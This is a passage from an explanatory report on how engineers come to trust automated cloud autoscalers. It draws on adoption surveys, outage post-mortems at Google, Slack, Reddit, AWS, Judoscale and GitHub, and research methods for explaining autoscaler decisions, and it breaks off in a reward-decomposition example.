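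Service owners at Meta reported more trust in autoscaling, which Gao and colleagues attribute to better accuracy and transparency. They do not report how many owners were asked or what the questions were. The owners also asked for finer control and more visibility, whereas the Adobe owners were indifferent to the slider. Teams with information the system lacks, such as a launch date, probably have more use for detailed controls than teams that barely know their own usage.

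Owners at Meta also had reason to worry about cuts, because the system sometimes removed too much capacity in quiet periods, which risked a shortage when demand returned. Engineers then limited reductions to about 5% per half-hour cycle. At that rate, halving a service's capacity takes about seven hours, which gives people time to notice a mistake.

*STARIXNet* (2026), a paper on Walmart's autoscaler, reports that teams using the system confirmed savings of 10% to 50% by comparing regions, and that these savings agreed with simulations run before the teams joined. The paper also credits the system's flexibility, since teams could adjust thresholds and inputs for different seasons and events. An owner has better reason to trust a forecast that proves correct for their own application than a company-wide average. But the teams mostly checked savings, and an owner who fears a rare outage needs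 a longer record of reliability.

### Adoption without persuasion

By 2020, jobs on Autopilot accounted for over 48% of resource use across Google. This share is not a reliable measure of trust, because default enrolment can produce high adoption without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that of 1,000 owners, 150 want an autoscaler, 50 object to it and 800 never touch the setting. Adoption would be 15% if owners had to opt in and 95% if they had to opt out.

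Owners of small jobs may have trusted Autopilot, not cared, or not read the notice, and any of these would explain the lack of backlash at Google. The system's use for batch jobs is also unclear evidence of trust. Autopilot handles 88% of them by processor use, but Rzadca and colleagues suspect that their owners like not having to specify a limit. That is a good reason to use the system, but it requires little confidence in the limits it sets.

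The owners of large production jobs provide better evidence of persuasion, because their consent was required. They had seen the dashboard, heard about other teams' results and perhaps felt pressure to save money, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. Google did not compare these measures, for instance by showing simulated limits to only half of the owners and checking how many in each half signed up.

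Default enrolment can still lead to trust later, because it gives owners experience they would not have sought. After one service moved to Autopilot, its on-call engineers received fewer than one page a week instead of three, and the service had no out-of-memory kills for almost a year. Another service's kills fell from about 2,000 a day to a negligible number. Owners who had been resizing their jobs 8 or 12 times a month no longer had to. Google chose these examples, so they are not typical results, but they show benefits that go directly to the people who run a service, for whom undisturbed sleep is a stronger inducement than a lower company bill.

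### Who gets the saving and who gets the blame

An owner can believe everything the platform team says about a recommender and still refuse a cut that would benefit the company. In the shop's earlier figures, a good cut saves $200 and a failure loses $20,000, so cuts benefit the company on average if the recommender is right more than 99.0% of the time. At 99.5%, the company gains an average of $99 per cut. But if the owner gets credit for only a tenth of the saving and takes the full blame for a failure, the saving is worth only $20 to the owner, the threshold rises to 99.9%, and refusal makes sense. A better explanation of the recommendation would not change this, because the refusal does not come from a misunderstanding.

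Nobody has measured whether owners divide credit and blame this way, but engineers describe the pattern. In a survey by CloudBolt, a company that sells automated resizing for Kubernetes, one practitioner said that a team that had a major incident six months earlier will not change its resource settings for a year, even if the recommendation is technically perfect. An engineer then has to convince the team that the number is safe, the practitioner said. Another respondent, in CloudBolt's *The Kubernetes Automation Trust Gap No One Talks About* (2026), wanted "resilience during the worst five minutes of the quarter", which average savings do not address.

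In *CloudBolt COO defines Kubernetes automation at the speed of trust*, Rajabi, the company's chief operating officer, argues that engineers hesitate because they have had to restore systems after high-confidence automated actions failed, and then explain the incident to their managers. CloudBolt has a commercial interest in claiming that its product can overcome this hesitation, but the explanation is consistent with Google's experience that charging teams for reserved capacity had only limited effect.

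Application owners can also blame a recommendation for a fault in their own program. When one team at Google moved a job to Autopilot and it began running out of memory, the team blamed the algorithm that set the limit. A few weeks later, the team found a bug in its own program, which occasionally wrote to memory outside its assigned area. Rzadca and colleagues explain that tighter limits can expose errors that generous ones had hidden. The team's suspicion was reasonable at first, since the failures began after the change and a badly configured autoscaler would have produced the same symptoms. If the team had returned to manual limits, the failures might have stopped, which would have seemed to prove that Autopilot was at fault.

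Owners do not give the autoscaler comparable credit for the failures it prevents, because nobody is paged about an outage that did not happen. They will therefore remember more apparent mistakes than successes, unless something like Google's dashboard records both.

### What practitioners told CloudBolt in 2026

In March 2026, CloudBolt surveyed 321 Kubernetes practitioners at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 82% reported high or complete trust in the automated checks that guard software releases, and 59% said their organisations released software to production without manual approval. They were more cautious about resource changes. According to CloudBolt, 71% require human review before a resource change, and only 17% have continuous automatic optimisation.

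| What happens to the recommendation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| People review it, then apply it | 39% |
| The system applies it automatically within set bounds | 27% |
| People review it and sometimes apply it | 23% |
| People review it but rarely apply it | 7% |

The three answers that involve review add up to 69%, slightly less than the headline figure. More importantly, reviewing a recommendation does not mean rejecting it. The most common answer was that people accept the recommendation after reviewing it, and only 7% said they rarely accept recommendations. The survey did not measure whether reviewers catch the bad ones.

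The survey records opinions, mostly those of managers. Of the respondents who gave their role, 44% were engineering directors or vice-presidents, 31% led cloud infrastructure, and 25% led platform, reliability or operations teams. This last group trusted resource automation less than release automation by a wider margin than the directors did. A sample with more on-call engineers might well have shown less trust overall.

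Some organisations also trusted automation without fully adopting it, the reverse of the pattern under Google's default enrolment. In organisations with at least 100 clusters, 85.5% of respondents reported high or complete trust in automatic processor and memory changes, against 53.8% in smaller ones. Yet 79% of those large organisations had not fully automated the work. Operators can trust a system in general and still want to see each resource cut before it reaches production.

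CloudBolt also asked what would most increase respondents' trust. Of the 173 people who wrote an answer, 48% named visibility and transparency, which is about 83 people, or roughly a quarter of the full sample. CloudBolt sorted the answers by keyword, and one answer could count under several themes. About 25% mentioned guardrails (bounds on what the system may change), about 25% a proven track record, and 23% the ability to reverse a change.

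CloudBolt's later article, *What Teams Actually Need Before They’ll Let Right-Sizing Act in Production*, states that people did not ask for better recommendations. But a proven track record, which scored as high as guardrails, is largely evidence that the recommendations are good. The company's reading also favours a vendor whose product already offers visibility, guardrails and rollback. People can be wrong about what would change their minds, and so can designers, as Adobe's researchers were about the slider. Even if greater visibility did increase trust, it would help only where trust had been too low.

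CloudBolt bases its argument that manual review cannot continue partly on an inflated count. The company multiplies 100 clusters by 50 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs copies of an application) to get 5,000 possible decisions a day, and notes that 69% of respondents think manual work becomes impractical before 250. But copies of the same application usually share a limit, and most limits do not need to change every day. In Google's sample, Autopilot changed nothing on about 70% of job-days. Reviewing every change may still be too much work in a large organisation, but the gap between the number of decisions and what people can handle is probably far smaller than CloudBolt suggests.

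### What usage records show

Datadog, a cloud monitoring company, publishes usage data from thousands of its customers, which avoids some of the problems of a survey. Its *State of Containers and Serverless* found that by late 2025 over 64% of organisations using Kubernetes had adopted the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, up from about 55% in early 2024. Of those adopters, 86% used it in most or all of their clusters. Datadog also sells an autoscaler, and its customers tend to be keener on cloud technology than most companies, so adoption elsewhere may be lower.

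Spare capacity barely changed over a similar period. *Cloud modernization is advancing. Utilization isn’t* (CIO, 2026), by a Datadog researcher, compares the company's data from 2023 and 2025. In 2023, over 65% of Kubernetes workloads used less than half of the processor time and memory they requested. In October 2025, 72% used less than half of the processor time they requested, and 62% less than half of the memory. Organisations were letting software change the number of copies but leaving the size of each copy largely unchanged. The researcher notes that vertical scaling, which adjusts that size, remains rare and is often used only for recommendations.

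One would expect this pattern if owners readily accept additions and resist cuts to their safety margins, but it has other explanations. According to Cloud Native Now's *Datadog Report Details Increased Adoption of Containers*, an earlier Datadog report found that fewer than 1% of users had the Vertical Pod Autoscaler, partly because its makers advise against running it alongside the horizontal one. Some owners may never have revisited a figure that a colleague chose years ago. Low utilisation shows that much of the capacity sits idle, but not whether anyone received or rejected a recommendation to reduce it.

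*How we saved over $3 million in idle compute costs*, by Simonov, Driscoll and colleagues, describes the same technical conflict at Datadog. Rapid, an internal platform team that supports more than 1,800 services, could not run the standard vertical autoscaler alongside its horizontal one, so it sized copies by hand. When Datadog built a product that handled both, Rapid inspected and adjusted the recommendations, then configured 3,000 deployments in one day. As well as cutting allocations, the product raised them for services that had been running at full processor capacity.

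Datadog says it has since extended the system to about 30,000 deployments and eliminated more than $3 million a year in idle capacity. A rate of 3,000 deployments per eight-hour day is about six a minute. Only the platform team had to change its mind for the expansion to happen.

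## What happens when people rely on automated allocation too much?

A resource-allocation system that acts on a false measurement can remove capacity from a busy service before anyone notices. Companies' accounts of such outages mostly describe systems that followed their rules but received bad input. Few describe an operator who reviewed a wrong decision and accepted it. More often, the system acted before anyone could object, or people assumed it was working because no alarm had gone off. These accounts are a skewed sample because companies mainly publish them after failures that customers noticed.

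### Google: usage recorded as zero

On 14 December 2020, people around the world could not log in to Gmail, YouTube or Google's cloud services. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*, the outage lasted 47 minutes and came from the automated system that manages quotas for Google's User ID Service, which keeps a unique identifier for each account. A quota limits how much of a resource a service can use, and the resource in this case was storage.

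In October 2020, Google began moving its login tools to a new storage system and misreported usage in the process, according to Bergen and Grant's *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* (2020). The quota system received a usage figure of zero, and Google blamed this error for the Gmail and YouTube outage, as SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) reports. The quota system cut the login service's capacity, which would have been sensible if the service had been idle.

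The cut was automatic, so presumably no engineer saw the zero and approved the change. The migration had begun at least six weeks earlier, so people may have had time to spot the wrong figure, but few would have had a reason to look while logins still worked.

### Slack: waiting servers that looked idle

The messaging service Slack went down on 4 January 2021, the first working day of the year for many of its users. In its post-mortem, Slack explains that its traffic rises almost overnight at that time of year, from its lowest level to one of its highest. Its servers communicate through network hubs that AWS runs and scales automatically. One hub did not scale up fast enough and began dropping packets.

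Slack's web servers then spent more time waiting for replies from other systems, which uses little processor time. The autoscaler tracked processor use and the share of worker threads in use (each thread handles one request at a time). When processor use fell, it removed servers. The Kubernetes scaling formula would also remove servers that were still needed. If the web shop runs ten copies with a target of 60% processor use, and a network fault brings use down to 30%, the formula gives 10 × 30 ÷ 60 = 5 copies, even though all ten are at capacity, with shoppers waiting for a page.

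Slack's engineers stopped the removals by switching off downscaling by hand. They had already undone that day's software changes, which turned out to be unrelated, and reported network trouble to AWS. They had also lost their dashboards, which depended on the same hub, so several of them had logged in to individual servers to investigate. The autoscaler shut down those servers while they were working on them.

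As waiting requests filled the worker threads, the autoscaler reversed course and tried to add 1,200 servers in 14 minutes. Slack needed more servers, but the program that sets them up relied on the same faulty network and broke down under the load. AWS engineers had to enlarge the hub by hand. Slack was usable again at about 9:15 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two hours after it went down.

The removals made the outage worse and harder to diagnose, but they did not start it. Slack had relied more heavily on AWS's hub, which it expected to add capacity automatically. Slack's staff knew when the holidays ended, but the hub's scaling software evidently did not account for that date. Slack has since set a reminder to ask AWS for extra capacity at the end of the next holiday season.

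### Reddit and AWS: healthy servers that looked dead

Reddit's engineers switched off their autoscaler as a precaution before migrating to a new server registry on 11 August 2016. The site's servers reported to the existing registry, and the autoscaler replaced any that stopped reporting. In the talk *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, Williams, the leader of Reddit's infrastructure development team, describes the plan: start the new registry, stop the autoscaler, point the servers at the new registry, then repoint and restart the autoscaler.

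Engineers had moved about a third of the servers to the new registry when Puppet, a program that regularly restores machines to their prescribed settings, switched the autoscaler back on. The autoscaler was still reading the old registry, where the moved servers no longer reported, so it treated them as failed and shut them down. *Reddit's Architecture* (2017), the slides for the talk, puts the loss at hundreds of servers, and Williams puts it at about a third of the total.

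The engineers soon realised what had happened, but recovery was slow because the autoscaler had also shut down many caches, which keep frequently used data in memory. The replacement caches started empty, and the databases behind them could not handle the extra requests. The site was down for over an hour and did not run normally until three hours after the outage began, according to The Register (2016).

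A similar misreading prolonged a much larger outage at AWS in October 2025, which began with a fault in the software that manages internet addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that an automated health checker for load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, brought new servers into use before their network settings had reached them. Healthy machines alternately failed and passed the check, so the software repeatedly removed them and put them back. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. They could have intervened earlier, but they first had to find the cause, and switching off the removals also took away a protection against real failures.

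### Judoscale and GitHub: capacity that never came

An autoscaler can also fail by doing nothing, which is harder to notice. On 7 August 2025, Judoscale, a small company whose autoscaler serves over 1,000 teams, stopped adding servers for most of its customers for about 12 hours. *Post-mortem* (McCrea, 2025), an account by the company's owner, explains that Judoscale groups measurements into ten-second periods. Every ten seconds, a program found the latest period in the database and compared each customer's measurements from that period with the customer's thresholds. When one customer sent a measurement dated far in the future, the program took that date as the latest period, found no measurements from other customers in it, and added no servers for them.

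The program that removes servers uses a longer stretch of data, so it kept working. An application could therefore lose servers overnight and be unable to add more in the morning.

Judoscale always has a developer on call, and its alarms cover stopped jobs, delayed data and slow responses. None of these occurred during the failure. The developers learned of it only when one of them started work and found 30 support messages instead of the usual one or two. Many customers had noticed before the company did. Judoscale now has an alarm for unusual scaling patterns, which would catch a program that runs on time but does nothing useful.

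GitHub had an outage of almost eight hours on 17 August 2026. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that an autoscaling policy tracked a service but not its sidecar, a helper program that runs beside the service and handles its network traffic. The sidecar reached its limit, the autoscaler did not add capacity, and the failure spread to load balancers that were already facing a new peak in traffic.

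### Would an explanation have exposed the error?

The explanations below are invented, but each is consistent with what the company reported about its system.

| Outage | Explanation | What a reader had to know to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Cut the quota because usage was zero | The login service is never idle |
| Slack | Removed servers because processor use fell | The servers were waiting on a faulty network |
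| Reddit | Shut down servers because they stopped reporting | Those servers had just moved to another registry |
| Judoscale | Added nothing because the latest period has no figures | The customer was sending figures all the time |
| GitHub | Added nothing because the service was below its threshold | The sidecar had a limit of its own |

Google's error would have been the easiest to catch, since almost anyone at the company could have seen that zero usage was absurd for the login service. But someone would have had to read the message and notice which service it was about. A quota system at a large company probably finds many abandoned projects with zero usage, and the message about the login service would have looked the same as the messages about those projects.

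At Slack, an explanation that attributed the server removals only to falling processor use would have been accurate but unhelpful, because falling use normally means falling demand. An engineer who also saw that worker threads were filling up could have worked out that the servers were waiting. At Reddit, an explanation of each shutdown would have arrived too late to save that server. A notice that the autoscaler had restarted could have helped more, because it would have shown the engineers that their belief about the autoscaler was wrong.

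GitHub's case gives the most reason to doubt that explanations will prevent over-reliance. An accurate explanation of the autoscaler's decisions would have covered only what the autoscaler measured, and the problem was in something it did not measure. An engineer who read the explanation might have become more confident that capacity was sufficient.

### Accepting a wrong decision and never seeing it

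Operators can over-rely on a particular automated decision only if they have a chance to stop it. Apparently nobody had that chance with Google's quota system. Slack's engineers overrode their autoscaler. Reddit's engineers switched theirs off in advance but relied too much on it staying off, and Puppet restarted it. Williams points out that the restart would have been harmless if the autoscaler's program had begun with a command to exit.

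People had relied on the automation too much earlier, when they designed the systems or decided how much authority to give them. Reddit's designers let the autoscaler shut down any number of servers based on data from one registry, and used it for caches as well as for servers that hold no data. Judoscale's developers assumed that their alarms covered every serious failure. Better explanations for the engineer on duty would not have corrected these choices. Reddit and AWS planned safeguards that work even when nobody is watching. Reddit's new autoscaler will not act on too many servers at once, and AWS promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

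### What operators lose when automation works well

People who get a chance to intervene may be poorly prepared. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation removes the easy parts of an operator's job and can make the hard parts harder. The paper concerns industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated what they could and left operators to monitor the automation and take over when it failed.

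Operators need skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After years of watching automation, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Cloud engineers would mostly lose knowledge. If the web shop's team has not sized the application by hand for three years, it may no longer know how many copies to run during a sale.

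Operators also need to know the system's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a sense of what the process was doing. An on-call engineer called at night has to start from the alarm message, without that preparation.

Watching for rare faults is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An automatic alarm has to do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. At Judoscale, customers noticed the failure. People also cannot check each decision as it happens if the company installed the software because it decides faster and better than they do. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

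Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Autopilot's rising limit would have concealed the memory leak at Google described earlier if nobody had been watching. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and recommended that operators practise manual control briefly each shift or on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training because they give operators the least practice.

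Bainbridge suggested that if people must check individual decisions, the computer should use methods they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. This favours a threshold rule over a learned autoscaler wherever an engineer has to approve each change. Bainbridge also speculated that operators may learn less about a process when a display is so clear that they do not have to think about the process. An easy explanation could have the same effect.

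The outages support only part of this argument. Reddit's engineers quickly worked out what had happened, and Slack's engineers switched off downscaling during the outage, so neither group had obviously lost its skill. Slack's engineers did not know the current state of their system, but mainly because their dashboards had failed.

### Is rare checking complacency?

Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a reliable system too little. The main objection to this term is that checking takes time, so nobody can judge how much monitoring is enough without weighing that time against the harm a missed fault would cause.

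Suppose the shop's team checks its autoscaler every T days. Each check costs c in working time, silent faults begin at an average rate of f per day, and each day of an unnoticed fault costs H. A fault lasts T ÷ 2 days on average before the next check finds it, so

average cost per day = c ÷ T + f × H × T ÷ 2

The first term falls as checks become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal:

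best T = √(2c ÷ (f × H))

If a check costs c = $25, a fault occurs once in 1,000 days, and an unnoticed fault costs H = $2,000 a day, the best interval between checks is √(50 ÷ 2) = 5 days. Checks and unnoticed faults then cost an average of $10 a day in total, against $26 with daily checks. A fault goes unnoticed for two and a half days on average, and the team could easily look negligent in a post-mortem even though its schedule was the best available. If an unnoticed fault costs $50,000 a day, the best interval is one day.

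*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied similar reasoning to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. It calculated the best way to divide attention and compared this with data from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored it less efficiently, which seems to support the view that they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. In this model, the automation's reliability didn't affect the best pattern of checking, while in the shop's calculation, rarer faults justify rarer checks. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends partly on how the researcher models the task.

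The argument for checking rarely also assumes that the team knows how often faults occur. After 1,000 days without a fault, the team can be 95% confident only that faults occur less often than about once in 333 days. At that rate, the best interval between checks falls from five days to just under three. The fault rate also changes with circumstances. The failures at Google and Reddit arose from migrations, and Slack's came at the end of a holiday. A team that reasonably checks its autoscaler once a week in a quiet month may therefore need to watch it continuously on the day it moves its servers.

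## What explanations can an autoscaler give, and how are they produced?

An explanation of an autoscaler's decision can range from one line in a log to a simulation of what might have happened instead. For a threshold rule, the explanation can be the calculation itself. Researchers usually explain a learned system by building a second program, whose account can differ from what the system did. They have tested most of these programs on video streaming and computer networks, and only a few on servers, processors or memory.

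### What engineers ask for

For *Hitchhiker's Guide for Explainability in Autoscaling* (2023), Klinaku, Speth and colleagues asked ten people from industry and academia, mostly operations engineers and software architects, what they wanted an autoscaler to explain. The participants discussed an example application in half-hour sessions and then filled in a questionnaire. Nearly all had used the Kubernetes Horizontal Pod Autoscaler. To understand its behaviour, some compared its event records with other measurements, while the others had no set procedure.

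Nearly all the participants asked similar questions: why the autoscaler did or did not scale, when, by how much, and why by that amount. Some also wanted forecasts and answers to what-if questions. Participants needed this information mainly after a failure or a missed service-level objective, but also before an expected surge and when the autoscaler had added too much capacity.

Klinaku and colleagues list 14 requirements. Eleven come from the workshop, including a timeline of past decisions, the alternatives the autoscaler could have chosen, and a way to ask for an explanation. The other three come from an earlier thesis based on interviews with five engineers at one organisation. These concern control more than explanation, such as the ability to override scaling rules for a set period. The researchers acknowledge that ten people is a small sample and that the example application may have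 steered their answers. The list is good evidence of what some engineers want, but it does not show that meeting these requirements would improve their decisions.

The researchers also propose a scheme for comparing autoscalers that separates feature checklists from tests with people. A checklist records, for instance, whether an autoscaler can answer "what if" questions as well as "why" questions. The tests measure what users report, such as trust and confidence, and their speed and accuracy on a task. An autoscaler could pass every item on the checklist and make engineers more confident without making them more accurate. The researchers have not yet validated the scheme.

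### Logs of threshold rules

For a threshold rule, one log entry can hold the whole explanation. On the web shop's sale day, it might read: "10 copies, 300 page views each, target 100, 30 copies needed, 20 allowed in this step." An engineer can check the arithmetic and see which limit kept the number of copies below 30.

Such an entry is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual causes of the decision and not just a plausible story. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses a similar definition for image-recognition systems, requiring a faithful explanation to represent the model's internal computation. A faithful explanation can still describe a bad decision. In the earlier example, throttling hid most of the shop's demand, so the rule produced a target of 17 copies. A log of that calculation would have been faithful, even though the shop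 needed far more copies.

It is harder to log why an autoscaler did not scale. If it records only changes, an empty log could mean that demand was steady, a measurement was missing, or the program had stopped. If it records every calculation, the shop's engineers get 5,760 entries a day. A reasonable compromise is to record an unchanged figure only when a bound prevented a change or the autoscaler lacked data.

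Logs also cover one autoscaler at a time. Klinaku and colleagues describe an application in which one service scales on response time and another on processor load. If engineers configure them badly, the two autoscalers can make contradictory changes. Each log would be accurate, but an engineer would have to read them together to see why capacity kept swinging.

### Scoring the inputs

A learned model has no short formula to log. Feature attribution instead gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. One common score, the Shapley value, is the average change in the output from adding that input, over all combinations of the other inputs.

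Mekki, Brik and colleagues, in *XAI-Enabled Fine Granular Vertical Resources Autoscaler*, built a Kubernetes autoscaler around these scores. A model takes in six figures about an application's processor and memory and predicts whether its responses are too slow. If they are, the scores determine which resource the autoscaler increases. In the researchers' worked example, negative scores push the prediction towards "too slow":

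| Input | Processor | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the limit in use | −2.56 | −0.38 |
| Amount in use | +0.71 | +0.99 |
| Limit | −0.13 | −1.81 |
| Sum | −1.98 | −1.20 |

The processor figures pushed harder towards "too slow", so the autoscaler raised the processor limit from 0.25 to 0.5 cores and left memory alone.

The researchers then compared this autoscaler with a version that raised both limits whenever it predicted slow responses. Across 300 application instances, the version with scores allocated 39% less memory and about the same processor capacity, with similar response times. The scores therefore helped the software allocate resources, but nobody tested whether they help a person. The alternative was also crude, and a rule that raises whichever resource is closer to its limit might have saved as much.

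Attribution explains the model's prediction, not why the application is slow. In the study's data, the share of memory in use made no difference to the web server's response times, yet the memory limit had the second-strongest effect on the prediction above. These results are compatible because they measure different things, but the −1.81 does not prove that the server was short of memory. The model also detected only 74% of slow cases. In the rest, it predicted no problem, so the autoscaler had nothing to explain.

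Attribution can also fail to show why a system chose one action over another. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) examined a learned program that sets the picture quality of a video stream. The program chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in a similar one. A widely used attribution method identified the same main inputs for both options in both situations: recent download times, the sizes of recent pieces of video, and the amount of video already loaded. For the web shop, this would be like giving "traffic and processor use" as the reason both for adding a server and for not adding one.

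### Imitating the system with a simpler one

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. It is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes Metis, a tool that turns some of the neural networks used in networking into decision trees.

Metis runs the neural network, records what it does in each situation, and trains a tree on the records. Small errors can lead the tree into situations the network would not have got into. When that happens, the network takes over, and its corrections become new training data. Metis then gives more weight to situations in which a bad choice would do more harm:

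weight of a situation ∝ expected reward under the network's policy − expected reward after the worst available action

Suppose an autoscaler's expected reward is 40 on both a quiet night and a sale day. The worst action would reduce it to 39 on the quiet night and to 10 on the sale day. The weights are the differences, 1 and 30, so a record from the sale day appears 30 times as often in the tree's training data. Finally, Metis prunes the branches that matter least. For one video-streaming program, it cut a tree of up to 1,000 end points to 200, and viewing quality fell by less than 0.6%.

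Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the original's. A surrogate with high fidelity could still be wrong in the hours an engineer would want explained. For example, if it matched the shop's autoscaler in every hour of a 30-day month except the seven busiest hours of a sale, it would agree on 713 of 720 hourly decisions, or 99%. Metis's weighting reduces this risk only if the records contain a surge, because a situation missing from the records has a weight of zero. Fidelity also depends on which situations the researchers test, and the CrystalBox paper makes this explicit by defining fidelity over a chosen region of inputs.

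A surrogate can agree perfectly with the autoscaler and still be unfaithful to it. Suppose the shop's autoscaler uses page views, while the surrogate has learned to use processor use. In ordinary traffic the two rise and fall together, so the surrogate produces the same decisions from a different metric. Then a network fault like Slack's leaves the servers waiting, and processor use drops while shoppers keep requesting pages. The surrogate now predicts that the autoscaler will remove servers, but the autoscaler will keep them. An engineer who learned the system's behaviour from the surrogate might switch off scaling just when the shop needs it.

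Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Metis's interpretations can be wrong, but expect operators to spot the rare errors easily because the interpretations are concise. They did not test this with operators, and not all such trees are concise. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) used a later tool to build a tree for another video-streaming program. The tree had 195 decision points, or 61 after pruning, and the explanation of a single choice still included seven of them.

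A tree can also replace the network it imitates. The explanation is then certain to be faithful, because the tree that engineers read also makes the decisions. In Meng and colleagues' tests on two systems, this reduced performance by less than 2%, and in one of them the tree made decisions about 27 times faster. For the streaming program, the researchers also corrected a fault by giving the tree more examples of quality levels that the network had neglected. The corrected tree performed about 1% better than the network on average, but it could no longer be used to explain the network. If a tree can match a learned autoscaler as closely, engineers would have little reason to keep the original and explain it afterwards, and they would lose little performance by taking Bainbridge's advice to use methods that operators can follow.

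### Explaining decisions in engineers' terms

Engineers do not normally think in terms of seven thresholds on different measurements. Concept-based explanations use phrases such as "rapidly depleting buffer" or "volatile network conditions" instead. In Agua, a language model reads a survey of the field and proposes a list of concepts, which an engineer can edit. It also writes a description of each recorded situation, and software compares the descriptions with the concepts. A surrogate then learns to detect the concepts in the original program's internal calculations and to reproduce its decisions from them:

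score for a decision = sum over all concepts (weight × strength of the concept) + constant

The explanation consists of the terms of the sum. In one example, the streaming program picked a low picture quality although the video buffer was recovering. The largest contribution came from "extreme network degradation", which an engineer can grasp much faster than a path through a tree. The language model here helps build the surrogate. Language-model agents instead report on their own actions, which raises separate questions about reliability.

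Agua's surrogates matched the original programs' outputs with 93% to 99% fidelity in video streaming, traffic control and detecting attacks that flood a website with requests. But an explanation can include only the concepts on the list. Suppose the shop's list contains "rising demand" but nothing about repeated requests. After a network fault, shoppers reload pages that failed to appear, which increases the number of requests. The surrogate's explanation for the extra servers could well be "rising demand". An engineer would find that believable and might never look for the fault.

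In *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst checked how much Agua's concept lists leave out. A neural network turns its inputs into intermediate numbers before it produces a decision. The researchers measured how much of the variation in these numbers the concepts could account for. They rated the list for traffic control substantially complete and those for video streaming and attack detection moderately complete. On their scale, a moderately complete list fully covers only the strongest patterns, which make up between 50% and 70% of the variation.

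The missing variation may not matter much, since a network can hold information that has little effect on its decisions. Agua's high fidelity suggests that this is often true in the situations its designers tested. It is weaker evidence about unusual situations, where patterns that normally have no effect could become important. Kumar and Ahuja argue that simplifying a model to make it readable inevitably makes the explanation less faithful. If they are right, a longer list of concepts would help, but it would lose some of the simplicity that made concepts attractive.

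### Asking what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the system would have acted differently. For a threshold rule, such a situation can be found with arithmetic alone. The shop's autoscaler called for more than ten copies because each was receiving 300 page views. It would have kept ten if each had been receiving between 90 and 110, because it ignores differences within 10% of the target. For a learned system, a program has to find or generate such a situation.

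Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic present EARL, a software library with four methods of producing counterfactual explanations, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026). They tested it on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, where a learned program decides how many bikes to move between stations. One method looks for future events that would lead to a different decision, another changes past actions, and a third explores a tree of possible actions. The fourth learns from recorded data to generate alternatives without a search.

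| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible results | Inputs changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look ahead | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| Change the past | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |
| Search a tree of actions | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| Generate from recorded data | Under 0.001 seconds, after many hours of training | 82% | 69% |

An autoscaler that recalculates every 15 seconds would make two more decisions before the 35-second explanation arrived, and twelve before the slowest one. These delays could matter during an outage, but would hardly matter in an investigation the next morning. The generated explanations arrive almost instantly, but 18% of them describe impossible situations, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. Software could filter these out if someone wrote down every rule a possible situation must obey.

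The explanations are also less simple than the idea suggests. The bike program has 38 inputs, so even the method that changes the fewest alters about 12 of them at once. It would not help an on-call engineer much to learn that the autoscaler would have kept ten copies if twelve things had been different. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, and none of the results come from a cloud.

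The three search methods also need a simulator. Gajcin and colleagues had to modify theirs so that it could return to any chosen moment and try a different action. The shop's team can't return its live cluster to noon last Friday, so it would need a simulation of its traffic, servers and network, and the quality of the answers would depend on how accurate that simulation was.

An engineer who asks "what if?" may want to know what the autoscaler would have done if traffic had been lower, which EARL tries to answer. Or they may want to know what would have happened to the shop if the autoscaler had added a server. The simulator in Adobe's pilot answered part of this second question by previewing capacity under a proposed setting. Someone deciding whether to overrule the autoscaler needs the second kind of answer, because only the consequences show whether its choice was good.

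### Finding out which goal decided

A system trained by reinforcement learning often pursues several goals at once, such as fast responses, revenue and low cost. Reward decomposition shows how each goal affected a decision. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) uses it in a technique called XRL-DINE, which *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (2023) later examined with people. For each goal, a separate part of the system learns the total future reward expected from each action. The system adds up these values across goals and takes the action with the highest total.

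Suppose the shop's autoscaler can add a server, keep the current number or remove one, and has learned these values:

| Goal | Add | Keep | Remove | Keep minus add | Keep minus remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | +2.8 |
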